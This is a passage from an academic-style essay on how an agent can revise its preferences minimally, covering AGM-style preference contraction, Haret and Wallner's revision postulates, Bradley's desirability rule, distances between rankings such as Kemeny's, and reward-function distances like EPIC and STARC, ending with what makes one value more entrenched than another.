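c(A ≻ B) = |{C : A ≻ C and C ≻ B}| + 1

The extra one is A ≻ B itself. Each option C in between gives a separate derivation of A ≻ B, from A ≻ C and C ≻ B, so she must remove at least one of those two premises for every C. Removing C ≻ B for every such C is enough, because none of these premises can then be derived again. Giving up an incomparability takes two removals, since the set records it in both directions, and giving up an indifference takes two for every other option in the same group of equals.

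In an example from the paper, Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them, so she must give up her preference for apples over bananas. Because two fruits lie in between, she has to drop at least three preferences in total. Alechina and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Besides the preference for apples over bananas, Alice can drop her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges. There is also a third way that drops only three. The table also includes a removal that the paper gives as an example of a contraction that is not minimal. In each case, Alice then adds her new preference and draws the conclusions that follow by transitivity.

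| What Alice gives up besides apples over bananas | Her new ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | Banana, apple, pear, orange |
| Apples over pears, apples over oranges | Pear, orange, banana, apple |
| Apples over pears, oranges over bananas | Pear, banana, apple, orange |
| Apples over oranges, pears over oranges, pears over bananas | Orange, banana, apple, pear |

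All four removals leave remainders in AGM's sense, because if Alice put back any preference she had dropped, she could derive apples over bananas again. AGM allows a selection function to choose any of them. Counting the dropped preferences excludes only the last removal, which drops four instead of three.

Alechina and colleagues' algorithm always returns the first row. It finds the options between the two being compared, removes every preference for one of them over the lower option, and then removes the target preference itself. Its running time grows linearly with the number of options. They acknowledge that it could just as well have removed the comparisons with the higher option, and that for a single contraction either choice removes the same number of preferences. But the choice determines whether Alice's favourite fruit ends up being bananas or pears. The algorithm's choice suits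 her if she has learned that bananas are healthier than she thought. If she had instead learned that apples are less healthy than she thought, the input would still be "bananas are better than apples", and the algorithm would still move bananas above pears and oranges, although she had learned nothing about how bananas compare with either.

Five of the AGM postulates for contraction carry over to this setting: Closure, Inclusion, Vacuity, Success and Extensionality. A new postulate, Minimality, replaces Recovery. It requires that exactly |S| − c(p) preferences remain after an agent gives up a preference p that she holds. Alechina and colleagues prove that an operation satisfies these six postulates if and only if it is a minimal contraction.

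The recovery postulate fails here. If Alice uses the first row to give up her preference for apples over bananas and then adds it back, she does not regain her preference for pears over bananas. In the AGM theory, conditionals such as "if the lights are on, the shop is open" restore lost beliefs, but this language has no conditionals. The postulates here require the smallest change, unlike the AGM postulates for revising beliefs, because the language is simple enough to calculate in advance how many preferences Alice must give up. They still leave open which ones she gives up.

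Giving up several preferences at once is much harder. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges and oranges to bananas, and wants to stop preferring apples to either of the other fruits. If she uses the algorithm to give up her preference for apples over bananas, she also loses her preference for oranges over bananas. When she then gives up apples over oranges, she has lost all three preferences, though she could have kept oranges over bananas. To avoid this unnecessary loss, she has to look ahead, and the number of combinations to consider can grow exponentially.

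Alechina and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a known problem about cutting as few links as possible in a network so that certain pairs of points are no longer connected. Each point represents an option, and each link represents an indifference. Two options remain equally good as long as some path connects them, so a fast method for giving up indifferences would also solve the network problem. An efficient algorithm exists for sets that divide into suitably structured groups with no options in common, because the agent can deal with each group separately.

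### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Breaking a tie between equally small revisions requires further information. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) builds on the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that people can settle conflicts among their preferences by ranking the preferences themselves. It starts from a complete strict ranking of the options and assumes that the agent explicitly holds only the direct comparisons, which are those between neighbours, and infers the rest. For example, the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 has three direct comparisons: 1 ≻ 2, 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4. The agent also ranks the direct comparisons, possibly with ties, and this second ranking serves as an entrenchment ordering.

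The revision proceeds in steps:

1. Accept the new preference, together with every old comparison that is not part of a cycle with it.
2. Take the highest-ranked direct comparisons that are part of a cycle, and add them if this creates no contradiction. If it does, skip all the comparisons at that level.
3. Do the same at each lower level in turn.

Suppose the agent with the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 learns that 3 is better than 1. She holds 1 ≻ 2 most firmly, and holds 2 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 4 equally firmly. She starts with 3 ≻ 1 and keeps her preferences for 1, 2 and 3 over 4, since no cycle involves 4. She then adds 1 ≻ 2, which is consistent with these. She skips 2 ≻ 3 because it would create a cycle, as 3 ≻ 1 and 1 ≻ 2 already imply 3 ≻ 2. Her new ranking is 3, 1, 2, 4. If she had held 2 ≻ 3 more firmly than 1 ≻ 2, she would have ended with 2, 3, 1, 4. If she had held them equally firmly, she would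 have dropped both and had no view about how 2 compares with 1 or 3.

This procedure does not always give up as few preferences as possible. In Alice's case the new preference forms a cycle with all three of her direct comparisons, so she must drop at least one. If she is least attached to preferring pears to oranges, she keeps apples over pears and oranges over bananas, and ends with orange, banana, apple, pear. Alechina and colleagues reject this ranking, the last row of the table, because it gives up one more preference than necessary. Alice also cannot build the ranking in the third row from the new preference and her direct comparisons alone. The results differ because this procedure counts only direct comparisons, while Alechina and colleagues also count inferred preferences. When Alice drops a direct comparison, she also loses the preferences she had inferred only from it.

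Haret and Wallner state four postulates:

- P1: The agent obtains the result by adding some of her old direct comparisons to the new information, and the result contains no cycle.
- P2: The result preserves every comparison that is not in conflict with the new information.
- P3: Revising by two inputs together yields nothing that she could not get by revising by one of them and then adding the other.
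- P4: If revising by one input and then adding the other creates no cycle, everything she gets in this way also belongs to the result of revising by both together.

The last two are meant to ensure that her choices reflect a stable ranking, but they can fail even for an agent whose ranking never changes. Suppose she starts with 1, 2, 3, 4 and holds 3 ≻ 4 least firmly. If she revises by 4 ≻ 1, she can keep both 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3, but must drop 3 ≻ 4. If she revises by 4 ≻ 1 and 3 ≻ 1 together, she must drop either 1 ≻ 2 or 2 ≻ 3. She can then keep 3 ≻ 4 without contradiction, so she keeps it even though she holds it least firmly.

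Haret and Wallner therefore apply P3 and P4 only to coordinated inputs. Roughly, two inputs are coordinated if any combination of old comparisons that could be kept with the first input can still be kept after adding the second, unless the second directly settles one of those comparisons. With this restriction, they prove that every ranking of the direct comparisons yields an operation satisfying all four postulates, and that every such operation comes from some ranking.

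The proof also shows how an observer could discover the ranking from the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts with the preference order 1, 2, 3, 4 and must accept both 2 ≻ 3 and 4 ≻ 1, she cannot keep both 1 ≻ 2 and 3 ≻ 4, so whichever she keeps is the one she holds more firmly. Haret and Wallner say they want to ensure that such choices are coherent, not to prescribe which is right. They give two sample rankings only as illustrations, one that treats all direct comparisons equally and one that favours those nearer the top of the list.

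In 2022, Haret and Wallner approached the problem in two further ways. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* first drops the ranking over comparisons and lets the agent move to the closest rankings of the options, as measured by some distance. In its example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy, then learns that the user prefers the comedy to the arthouse film. If distance is the number of reversed pairs, two rankings are equally close: comedy > arthouse > biopic and biopic > comedy > arthouse. The service has to keep both as possible results, because they share only the new preference, and recording that preference alone would also permit the complete reversal.

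Haret and Wallner prove that this problem arises for every distance that meets four reasonable conditions. The distance must be the same in both directions, must not depend on the names of the options, must increase with the number of reversed pairs, and must depend only on the part where the rankings differ. For any such distance, some revisions have results that no list of plain comparisons can express. Hansson's language avoids this problem because it contains disjunctions. A distance that treats all rankings other than the original as equally far away fails the third condition, but it always gives a single list. Under this distance, the agent discards all her old preferences whenever they conflict with the new one, much like the forgetful agent in the theory of belief.

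Their other model guarantees a single complete ranking by forbidding ties among the neighbouring comparisons. It has its own four postulates and representation theorem, and needs no coordination condition. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences (Extended Abstract)*, Haret and Wallner work through the four-option case with this model and again get 3, 1, 2, 4. The result has the same form as the starting point, so the agent can revise it again. To do so she needs a new ranking of comparisons, because different options are now neighbours. The model assumes that she already has one for every ordering she might reach.

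### Bradley's Bayesian alternative

The philosopher Richard Bradley represents an agent by a probability function p for her beliefs and a desirability function v for her preferences. His rule, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with Hansson's, covers changes in both. When only her preferences change, it reduces to a simple formula. Let A₁, …, Aₙ be a partition, that is, a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. If the agent gives these propositions new desirabilities, the new desirability of any proposition X is

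v\*(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ (v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) × p(Aᵢ | X)

She multiplies the change in the desirability of each Aᵢ by the probability of Aᵢ if X is true, and adds the total to the old desirability of X. Suppose the traveller who valued a sunny trip to Florida at 10 grows tired of beaches and now values it at 6. She still thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of sun and feels the same about hurricanes. The desirability of the trip falls from 8 to 8 + (6 − 10) × 0.9 = 4.4, which is still above the 2 for staying at home. The rule assumes that her conditional preferences stay the same, meaning that if she supposes a given Aᵢ is true, she ranks everything else as she did before.

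The formula doesn't help the diner choose new desirabilities, because she needs them before she can use it. Her three restaurants already form the partition, so when X is the Bangladeshi restaurant, the probability of X given X is 1 and the other probabilities are 0. The formula then becomes v\*(B) = v(B) + v\*(B) − v(B), which reduces to v\*(B) = v\*(B). If the Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants started at 3, 2 and 1, she could satisfy the new preference by lowering the Afghan to 0, raising the Chinese to 4, or swapping the two. These revisions have different effects on her other desirabilities. If dinner with a certain friend means an even chance of Afghan or Chinese food, its desirability was 2, and it becomes 0.5, 3.5 or 2, respectively. Bradley's rule calculates these effects correctly in all three cases but gives no reason to prefer one revision to another. Bradley has also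 shown that any change from one pair of probability and desirability functions to another fits the rule for some choice of partition, so the rule on its own doesn't exclude any revision.

Grüne-Yanoff blames this on the lack of a principle of conservatism in Bradley's model, and argues that Hansson's method does better. He admits that the comparison largely disadvantages the Bayesian model, which was designed for richer inputs than a single preference between two options. Hansson's method also has only a modest advantage in the diner's case, since it excludes one of the three rankings and leaves the other two tied.

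Grüne-Yanoff suggests that even this exclusion can be mistaken. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef. Then coming to prefer Chinese to Afghan food could be a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi food too. He concludes that the complete reversal C, B, A would be the best revision. But C, A, B also puts the Chinese restaurant above both of the others, and it keeps her old preference between them. So the example seems to show how a reason could break the tie that Hansson's count leaves, not that the count excluded the right answer. Such a reason is hard to represent in Hansson's model, which cannot require one preference to change when another does.

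### What stays fixed

All these methods keep the same set of options before and after the revision. Hansson counts differences between sets of pairs drawn from the same options, and he defines adding and removing an option as operations separate from revision and contraction. Alechina and colleagues explicitly set aside changes to the options, and Haret and Wallner assume a fixed finite set. Bradley's old and new desirability functions apply to the same propositions.

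If the temperature agent counted pairs anyway, the smallest change would be to have no preferences about quantum states at all. Its old and new states have nothing in common, so it loses all its old comparisons whatever it does next, and every new comparison adds to the total difference. Requiring it to rank the new states would not help, because for any finite number of states, every complete strict ranking contains the same number of pairs. A ranking that favours the old temperature would therefore be no closer to its former values than one that favours the greatest possible cold.

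## What counts as a small change to a value?

An agent who wants to revise her preferences as little as possible must be able to tell which of two revisions is smaller. Even when her options stay the same, she could count the comparisons she reverses, count the options she re-evaluates, add up how far her evaluations move, or consider how differently she will act. These methods can give different answers.

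### Three measures of similarity

Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures. The pairwise count comes from Hansson's method, where each reversed comparison scores 2. The other two apply to desirability functions like those in Bradley's model. The reassignment count is the number of options that get a new desirability. The total shift, which Bradley suggested to him, adds up how far each option's desirability moves.

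The diner gave the Afghan (A), Bangladeshi (B) and Chinese (C) restaurants desirabilities of 3, 2 and 1. Once she prefers C to A, she could rank them in three ways.

| New ranking | Pairwise count | Reassignment count | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 2/3 |

The first two rankings each require changing one desirability, the Afghan restaurant's to 0 or the Chinese restaurant's to 4. The complete reversal requires changing two, for example by swapping the values of those two restaurants.

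The total shift is harder to calculate, because adding a constant to every desirability leaves the preferences the same. Grüne-Yanoff therefore adjusts each new function until its average matches the old one. When the diner lowers the Afghan restaurant to 0, her values for A, B and C become 0, 2 and 1, which average 1. The old average was 2, so he adds 1 to each value to get 1, 3 and 2. These differ from the old values by 2, 1 and 1, a total of 4. Dividing by the sum of the old desirabilities, 6, gives the 2/3 in the table. His general formula divides by the average instead, which multiplies every score by the number of options and does not affect the comparison. In the complete reversal, A and C move by 2 each and B does not move, so the total is again 4.

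He counts this three-way tie against the total shift, since someone who reverses her whole ranking seems to have changed more than someone who moves one restaurant. But the tie appears only after he adds constants. Before that, the three revisions move the desirabilities by 3, 3 and 4, so the reversal is the largest. The result also depends on the equal gaps between the values. If the diner lowers A to 1.9 and raises C to 2.1, she reverses her whole ranking with a shift of only 2.2. This is reasonable if strength of preference matters, because someone who is almost indifferent between three restaurants can reverse her ranking without changing her mind about much. The scores also don't measure size in any absolute sense, because they depend on the starting numbers. If she had started at 13, 12 and 11, with the same preferences, each revision would score 4/36 instead of 4/6.

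With four options, the measures disagree about more than the reversal. Suppose the agent ranks A, B, C, D, with desirabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and again comes to prefer C to A. Twelve rankings place C above A, including these five.

| New ranking | Pairwise count | Reassignment count | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A, D | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
| C, A, B, D | 4 | 1 | 2/5 |
| C, B, A, D (A and C swap places) | 6 | 2 | 2/5 |
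| B, C, D, A (A moves to the bottom) | 6 | 1 | 3/5 |
| D, C, B, A (complete reversal) | 12 | 3 | 4/5 |

On all three measures, no revision is smaller than the first two rows and none is larger than the complete reversal. The measures differ on the two rows in between. If A and C swap places, two options get new desirabilities, but each moves by only 2, so the total shift is as small as in the first two rows. If A moves to the bottom, the reassignment count is as small as in the first two rows, but after the adjustment A has fallen by 3 and the others have each risen by 1. The pairwise count is 6 in both cases. Without the adjustment, both revisions would also have the same total shift, 4.

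### Does the cost of revision favour counting comparisons?

Grüne-Yanoff favours the pairwise count. It draws finer distinctions, giving the twelve rankings five different scores, while the other measures give three each. His main reason is that revising preferences takes effort. An agent has to work out which preferences she must give up and then do so, and he thinks the effort depends on how many comparisons she changes.

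Whether they do depends on how she stores her preferences. His favourite lunch spot has 23 items on its menu, which makes 253 comparisons. If he remembered each comparison separately, moving his favourite dish to the bottom would mean changing 22 of them. If he remembered a score for each dish, he would need to change only one. He comes close to granting this when he says that the reassignment count is most plausible if options and desirabilities are real items in the mind, so that revising means picking out an option, erasing its old desirability and writing in a new one. So the argument from effort supports the pairwise count only for agents who store comparisons, and which agents do so is a question for psychology.

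Some preferences are much harder to change than others, and Hansson's examples include appetites and addictions. A smoker may struggle for years to stop preferring a cigarette to a walk, yet easily rearrange a dozen preferences among sandwiches. If we only count the preferences that change, giving up the cigarette is the smaller change. An agent could use Hansson's priority marks to correct this, but the result would then depend on her marks as well as the count.

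A better argument for comparing pairs is that pairwise comparisons can record gaps in someone's preferences. Suppose two diners both prefer A to B and C to B. The first also prefers A to C, but the second has no view about that pair. Both then come to prefer B to A. The first diner must give up preferring either A to C or C to B, and the two changes are equally small. The second never preferred A to C, so Grüne-Yanoff concludes that she should reverse her preference between A and B and keep preferring C to B. He requires only that her preferences contain no cycle, since full transitivity would now commit her to preferring C to A. A single desirability function cannot represent the difference between the diners, because it gives every option a number and so compares every pair.

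### Kemeny and Snell's axioms

The pairwise count also has a mathematical defence. According to *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015), John Kemeny and J. L. Snell set out axioms for a distance between rankings and proved in 1962 that only one distance satisfies them. The requirements are:

- Metric: the distance is zero only between a ranking and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never more than the length of a detour through a third ranking.
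- Neutrality: renaming the options makes no difference.
- Betweenness: a ranking lies between two others if, on every pair of options, it agrees with at least one of them. The distances on either side of a ranking add up to the whole distance exactly when it lies between the other two.
- Segments: if two rankings differ only within a block of consecutive options, it makes no difference how high up the block is.
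- Unit: the smallest positive distance is 1.

When rankings may contain ties, a tie is treated as halfway between the two opposite preferences. Moving from A over B to a tie adds 1 to the Kemeny distance, and moving from the tie to B over A adds another 1. A reversed comparison therefore adds 2, and the distance between two complete rankings equals the pairwise count in the tables above.

For rankings without ties, rejecting the segments axiom does not help a critic who thinks the top of a ranking matters more than the bottom. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012), in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, prove that for such rankings this axiom follows from the others. Their proof works for the diner. Suppose that swapping her top two restaurants changes her ranking by a distance t, and swapping her bottom two changes it by a distance b. By neutrality, these distances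 do not depend on which restaurants she swaps. She can get from A, B, C to C, B, A by swapping the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again. She can also swap bottom, top, bottom. Every ranking along both routes lies between the start and the finish, so each route must add up to the same distance. Therefore 2t + b = t + 2b, which means t = b.

So the axiom to reject is betweenness. Farnoud and colleagues replace it with a weaker one. If two rankings disagree on more than one pair, the distances must add up for at least one ranking between them, but not necessarily for all. They also allow a distance of zero between some different rankings. The distances that satisfy the weaker axioms are exactly those that give each swap of neighbours a weight depending on its position, and then take the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one ranking into the other.

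They illustrate this with a list of the world's ten best cities to live in, which has Melbourne and Vienna at the top and Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth place. Swapping either pair reverses one comparison. If swapping the top two cities counts as a change of size 1, and each swap further down counts nine-tenths as much as the one above it, then swapping Toronto and Calgary is a change of about 0.73.

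A critic could also reject neutrality. Farnoud and colleagues point out that Toronto and Calgary are both in Canada, so swapping them is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of the quality of life there. Similarly, the diner may think the order of two similar restaurants matters little. Kemeny and Snell's theorem shows that using the pairwise count means accepting that every comparison matters equally, whatever its position and whichever options it compares, but it does not show that these critics are wrong.

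### Small changes in a ranking, large changes in conduct

One reason to give the top of a ranking more weight is that people use their preferences to choose the best option available. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, base a measure called the top-difference on this. It counts, across all menus, the options that are best under one ranking but not the other, where a menu is any set of two or more options that an agent might have to choose from. If she ranks five options, swapping the top two changes her choice on the eight menus that contain both, which gives a top-difference of 16. Swapping the bottom two changes her choice only on the menu that contains just those two, which gives 2. The Kemeny distance is 2 for either swap.

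They also compare a change of mind with a complete loss of preferences. Someone who ranks four options and swaps the second with the last reverses three comparisons, for a score of 6. If she instead becomes unable to compare any of them, she drops six comparisons and adds none, which also scores 6. But the swap changes her choice on only four of the eleven menus, while losing all her preferences leaves her no basis for choosing from any menu. The top-difference is 8 for the swap and 17 for the loss.

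The contrast is greater with longer lists. Suppose an agent ranks 100 options and moves the worst one to the top. She alters 99 of her 4,950 comparisons, or 2 per cent, and only one option needs a new desirability. But she will now choose that option whenever it is available, which is on about half of all possible menus. If she instead reverses the order of her bottom 50 options, she alters 1,225 comparisons, or about 25 per cent. Her choice then changes only on menus made up entirely of those 50 options, which are fewer than one in a quadrillion of all possible menus.

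These shares give every menu equal weight, but some menus are usually more likely than others. An agent who only chose between two options, and met every pair equally often, would choose differently 2 per cent of the time after the first change and 25 per cent of the time after the second. The pairwise count is a good measure of her conduct, but for someone who can always choose from the whole list, only the top option matters. Measuring a revision by its effect on conduct therefore requires knowing which choices the agent will face.

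Counting menus separates the two four-option revisions that tied on the pairwise count. Swapping A and C changes the agent's choice on eight of the eleven menus, and moving A to the bottom changes it on seven. But the rankings B, C, A, D and C, A, B, D tie, since each changes it on six. The diner's two smaller revisions (B, C, A and C, A, B) also tie, since each changes her choice on three of four menus. They tie on the weighted distances too, because each takes one swap at the top and one at the bottom, so she can't use any of these measures to choose between them.

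### Comparing reward functions

Counting menus treats every changed choice alike, whether the agent loses a little by it or a lot. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, have developed distances that account for the size of the loss. In their models, a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition, in which an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with a reward that comes t steps later multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

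Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why watching what an agent does is not enough. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

Comparing the numbers in two reward functions does not work either, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward does not change which policies are optimal, and neither does potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at a halfway point and 0 at the start and the goal. The agent receives an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for reaching the halfway point and 0.9 × 0 −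 10 = −10 for going on to the goal. The −10 comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9 and the two extras cancel. Over an infinite sequence of transitions, the discounted extras add up to minus the value of Φ at the starting state, which no policy can affect.

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes such differences in two steps. The first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

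C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average, and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. Two functions that differ only by potential shaping have the same standard version. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen range of transitions and converts it into a distance:

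D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the standard versions differ only in scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. It is a pseudometric. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a pseudometric can assign a distance of zero to two different functions. Because correlation ignores both scale and added constants, the second step also avoids the problem with the total shift. For the diner's desirabilities, the distance is about 0.87 for each of the two revisions that move one restaurant, and 1 for the complete reversal.

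EPIC also limits how much an agent can lose. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions. If the agent follows an optimal policy for R₂ instead of one for R₁, the return it loses, as measured by R₁, is at most

16K × ‖R₁‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the rewards. K is small when the chosen range of transitions gives enough weight to those that the two policies actually make. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the possible loss, even in an environment with different rules for moving between states. But the limit is loose. With ten states, four actions and equal weight on every transition, K can be as high as 400, and a distance of 0.1 would then guarantee nothing.

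Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to show what happens when the coverage is poor. In a maze, Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the real goal. With transitions sampled from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, while a reward function learned from preferences was further away, at 0.069. Yet policies trained on the learned function averaged a true return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward, while those trained on Mirage averaged −30.4. Adding transitions from an expert policy to the random ones raised Mirage's distance to 0.397. Two sets of values can therefore look almost identical in the situations an agent usually meets and lead to very different behavior elsewhere. But wider coverage can include situations that a learned reward function wasn't trained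 on, where its values may be inaccurate, an objection that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises against EPIC's standard versions.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. Like EPIC, these distances ignore scale and potential shaping. They also ignore how a function divides reward among an action's possible results, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Two functions have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies, not just the best ones, in the same order.

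Suppose an agent switches to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high as its old one. Its loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂. Some switch of this kind always loses at least a smaller constant times that distance. The worst loss is therefore small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, and they regard this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between reward functions.

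They also prove that EPIC lacks the first of these guarantees. EPIC limits the loss only relative to the size of the rewards. If an agent receives most of its reward whatever it does, a loss that is small by that measure can still be all the reward that depended on its choices. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

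The stronger guarantee holds only for a given set of rules about which actions lead to which states. If the agent learns that a corridor has flooded, the STARC distance between two reward functions can change even though both functions stay the same. EPIC does not depend on these rules, but it cannot guarantee that distant functions lead to different results. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee this in every environment. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies have the same expected return, so no choice of reward function can make the agent do worse.

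### The need for shared states

EPIC and STARC both assume that the two reward functions cover the same states and actions. Both use a reward from each function for every transition, EPIC to correlate the rewards and STARC to measure the gap between the functions. They therefore cannot compare the temperature agent's old values with its new ones, and neither can the Kemeny distance or the top-difference.

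The agent can compare two candidates for its new values without first matching old states to new ones, since both candidates apply to quantum states. If their STARC distance is zero, they rank all policies in the same order, so under the rules the agent currently believes in, it does not matter which one it adopts.

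## What could make one value more entrenched than another?

Minimal change often leaves an agent with several equally small revisions, and she can choose among them by ranking the things she might give up. For beliefs, this ranking is called entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief's entrenchment reflects its explanatory power and its usefulness in inquiry or deliberation.

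Doyle (1991) argues in *Rational Belief Revision* that the reasons for protecting beliefs are economic rather than logical. Beliefs help people act and take effort to acquire, so dropping them needlessly is wasteful, even though it creates no inconsistency. We could say the same about values if we knew what values are useful for. We can compare beliefs by how well they serve inquiry. But if a value is useful only because it helps an agent satisfy her other values, we still need to know how firmly she holds those.

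### Possible grounds

One proposal is that ends are more entrenched than means. Suppose a violinist wants to play music for its own sake, and wants money mainly to pay for other things. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* describes a computer program that treats derived attitudes similarly. It records the reasons for each belief or desire, and drops a derived one once no independent reason for it remains. This explains why the violinist would stop wanting a second job if it turned out to be unpaid. But this only ranks a means below the ends it serves. Someone might want pistachio ice cream for its own sake and health insurance only as a means, but would probably give up the ice cream first.

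The closest counterpart to explanatory power is the number of other preferences that a value supports. When the program finds a contradiction, it sorts the beliefs that produced it by which depend on which. The article compares this to calculating an entrenchment ordering. Counted by the preferences it supports, money ranks high for the violinist, because her preferences about flats, instruments and holidays all depend on it. If she stopped caring about money, she would have to rethink them all. But this count measures how much work a revision would take, which can differ from how much she cares. If everything became free, she would lose interest in money at once. A promise to a dead friend may support none of her other preferences and still be among the last things she would give up.

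A value might also be entrenched because the agent wants to have it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who wishes his craving did not move him with one who is happy to act on it. The first addict's second-order preference, a preference about his own preferences, gives him a reason to give up the craving before his other desires. The encyclopedia describes operations that lower a sentence in an entrenchment ordering without removing it. A similar operation on values would suit an addict who has resolved to quit but has not yet managed to.

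Higher-order preferences cover only some cases, since few people have a view about whether they ought to like pistachio ice cream. It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should have more authority than others. If their authority comes from a third-order preference, we can ask the same question about that one.

Amartya Sen went further and suggested ranking whole preference orderings, for instance by how moral they are. Suppose the diner ranks all six orderings of her three restaurants this way. Once she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one, she can pick the best of the three orderings that remain. She does not need to measure similarity, and may well pick the complete reversal of her original ordering. Sen's suggestion therefore breaks the tie, but the diner no longer follows minimal change unless she ranks orderings by how close they are to her original one.

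A value might also be more entrenched because it is felt more strongly. In Haret and Wallner's example of the streaming service, if the user's revised ranking keeps the arthouse film above the biopic but no longer puts the biopic above the comedy, they infer that the user's preference for the arthouse film over the biopic was the stronger one. We can also use gambles to measure the strength of preferences without looking at revisions. If the diner gives the Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants utilities of 10, 2 and 1, she prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi eight times as strongly as Bangladeshi to Chinese. If she keeps the stronger preference, she ranks them Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi.

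People do not always hold their strongest preferences most firmly. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has an intense craving and would gladly be rid of it. A citizen may only slightly prefer voting to staying at home, yet no argument would change her mind.

Finally, a value may be entrenched because the agent has held it for a long time. The violinist has stayed attached to her childhood home for thirty years, which is some evidence that she would miss it. But a preference can also last because its owner has never examined it, while a newer one may come from experience. Doyle lists both long standing and recent adoption among the reasons people give for keeping one belief over another. He also lists the probability that a belief is true, which has a counterpart for values only if values can be true or false.

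### When the grounds disagree

These grounds can conflict. Suppose three of them rank the violinist's values as follows.

| Ground | Most entrenched | Second | Least entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for other preferences | Money | Music | Home |
| Higher-order endorsement | Music | Home | Money |
| Strength of feeling | Home | Money | Music |

Money ranks above music on two of the three grounds, music above home on two, and home above money on two. If she goes by the majority, she gets a cycle, which can't be an entrenchment ordering because those have to be transitive.

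Other ways of combining the grounds have problems too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about combining the preferences of several people, and Doyle uses a version of it that he developed with Michael Wellman. It treats each ground as a voter, who may have no opinion about some pairs. Doyle applies it to choices between belief states, but the proof does not depend on what the voters are ranking. If there are more than two alternatives, no method of combining the grounds meets all these conditions:

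- It works for any set of rankings and always gives a transitive result.
- If at least one ground puts X above Y and none puts Y above X, the result puts X above Y.
- The result for X and Y depends only on how the grounds rank X and Y.
- No single ground always gets its way.
- If any ground compares X and Y, the result compares them too.

The violinist can avoid the problem by ranking the grounds. If she follows endorsement, and uses the other grounds only where endorsement doesn't settle the order, she ranks music first, then home, then money. But this gives up the condition that no ground always overrides the others. Doyle finds such fixed priorities inflexible and expects that somebody would have to keep adjusting them by hand. Another solution is to show that only certain kinds of ranking ever come up, which might make a fair method possible.

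### Wanting to be rescued

Even if an agent has settled on a ground for ranking her values, they may not fit Gärdenfors's postulates for entrenchment. According to the encyclopedia, AGM grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, but people who later applied it to norms had to modify it extensively.

Dominance requires whatever follows from a belief to be at least as entrenched as the belief itself. Another postulate, Minimality, puts all sentences outside the belief set in the lowest place. The two can conflict when applied to what someone wants instead of what she believes. For example, a sailor may want to be rescued from danger without wanting to be in danger. "I am rescued from danger" implies "I am in danger", so Dominance requires being in danger to rank at least as high as being rescued. But Minimality ranks it lower, because she doesn't want it.

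Jeffrey's desirabilities show that her attitudes are reasonable. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her boat is sinking and, if it is, an even chance of rescue. She values being safe all along at 10, being rescued at 8 and drowning at −40. Her prospects are then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × (−40) = −3. Learning that she will be rescued would raise this to 8. Learning only that she is in danger would lower it to the average of 8 and −40, which is −16. So the news that she will be rescued is good and the news that she is in danger is bad, even though the first implies the second.

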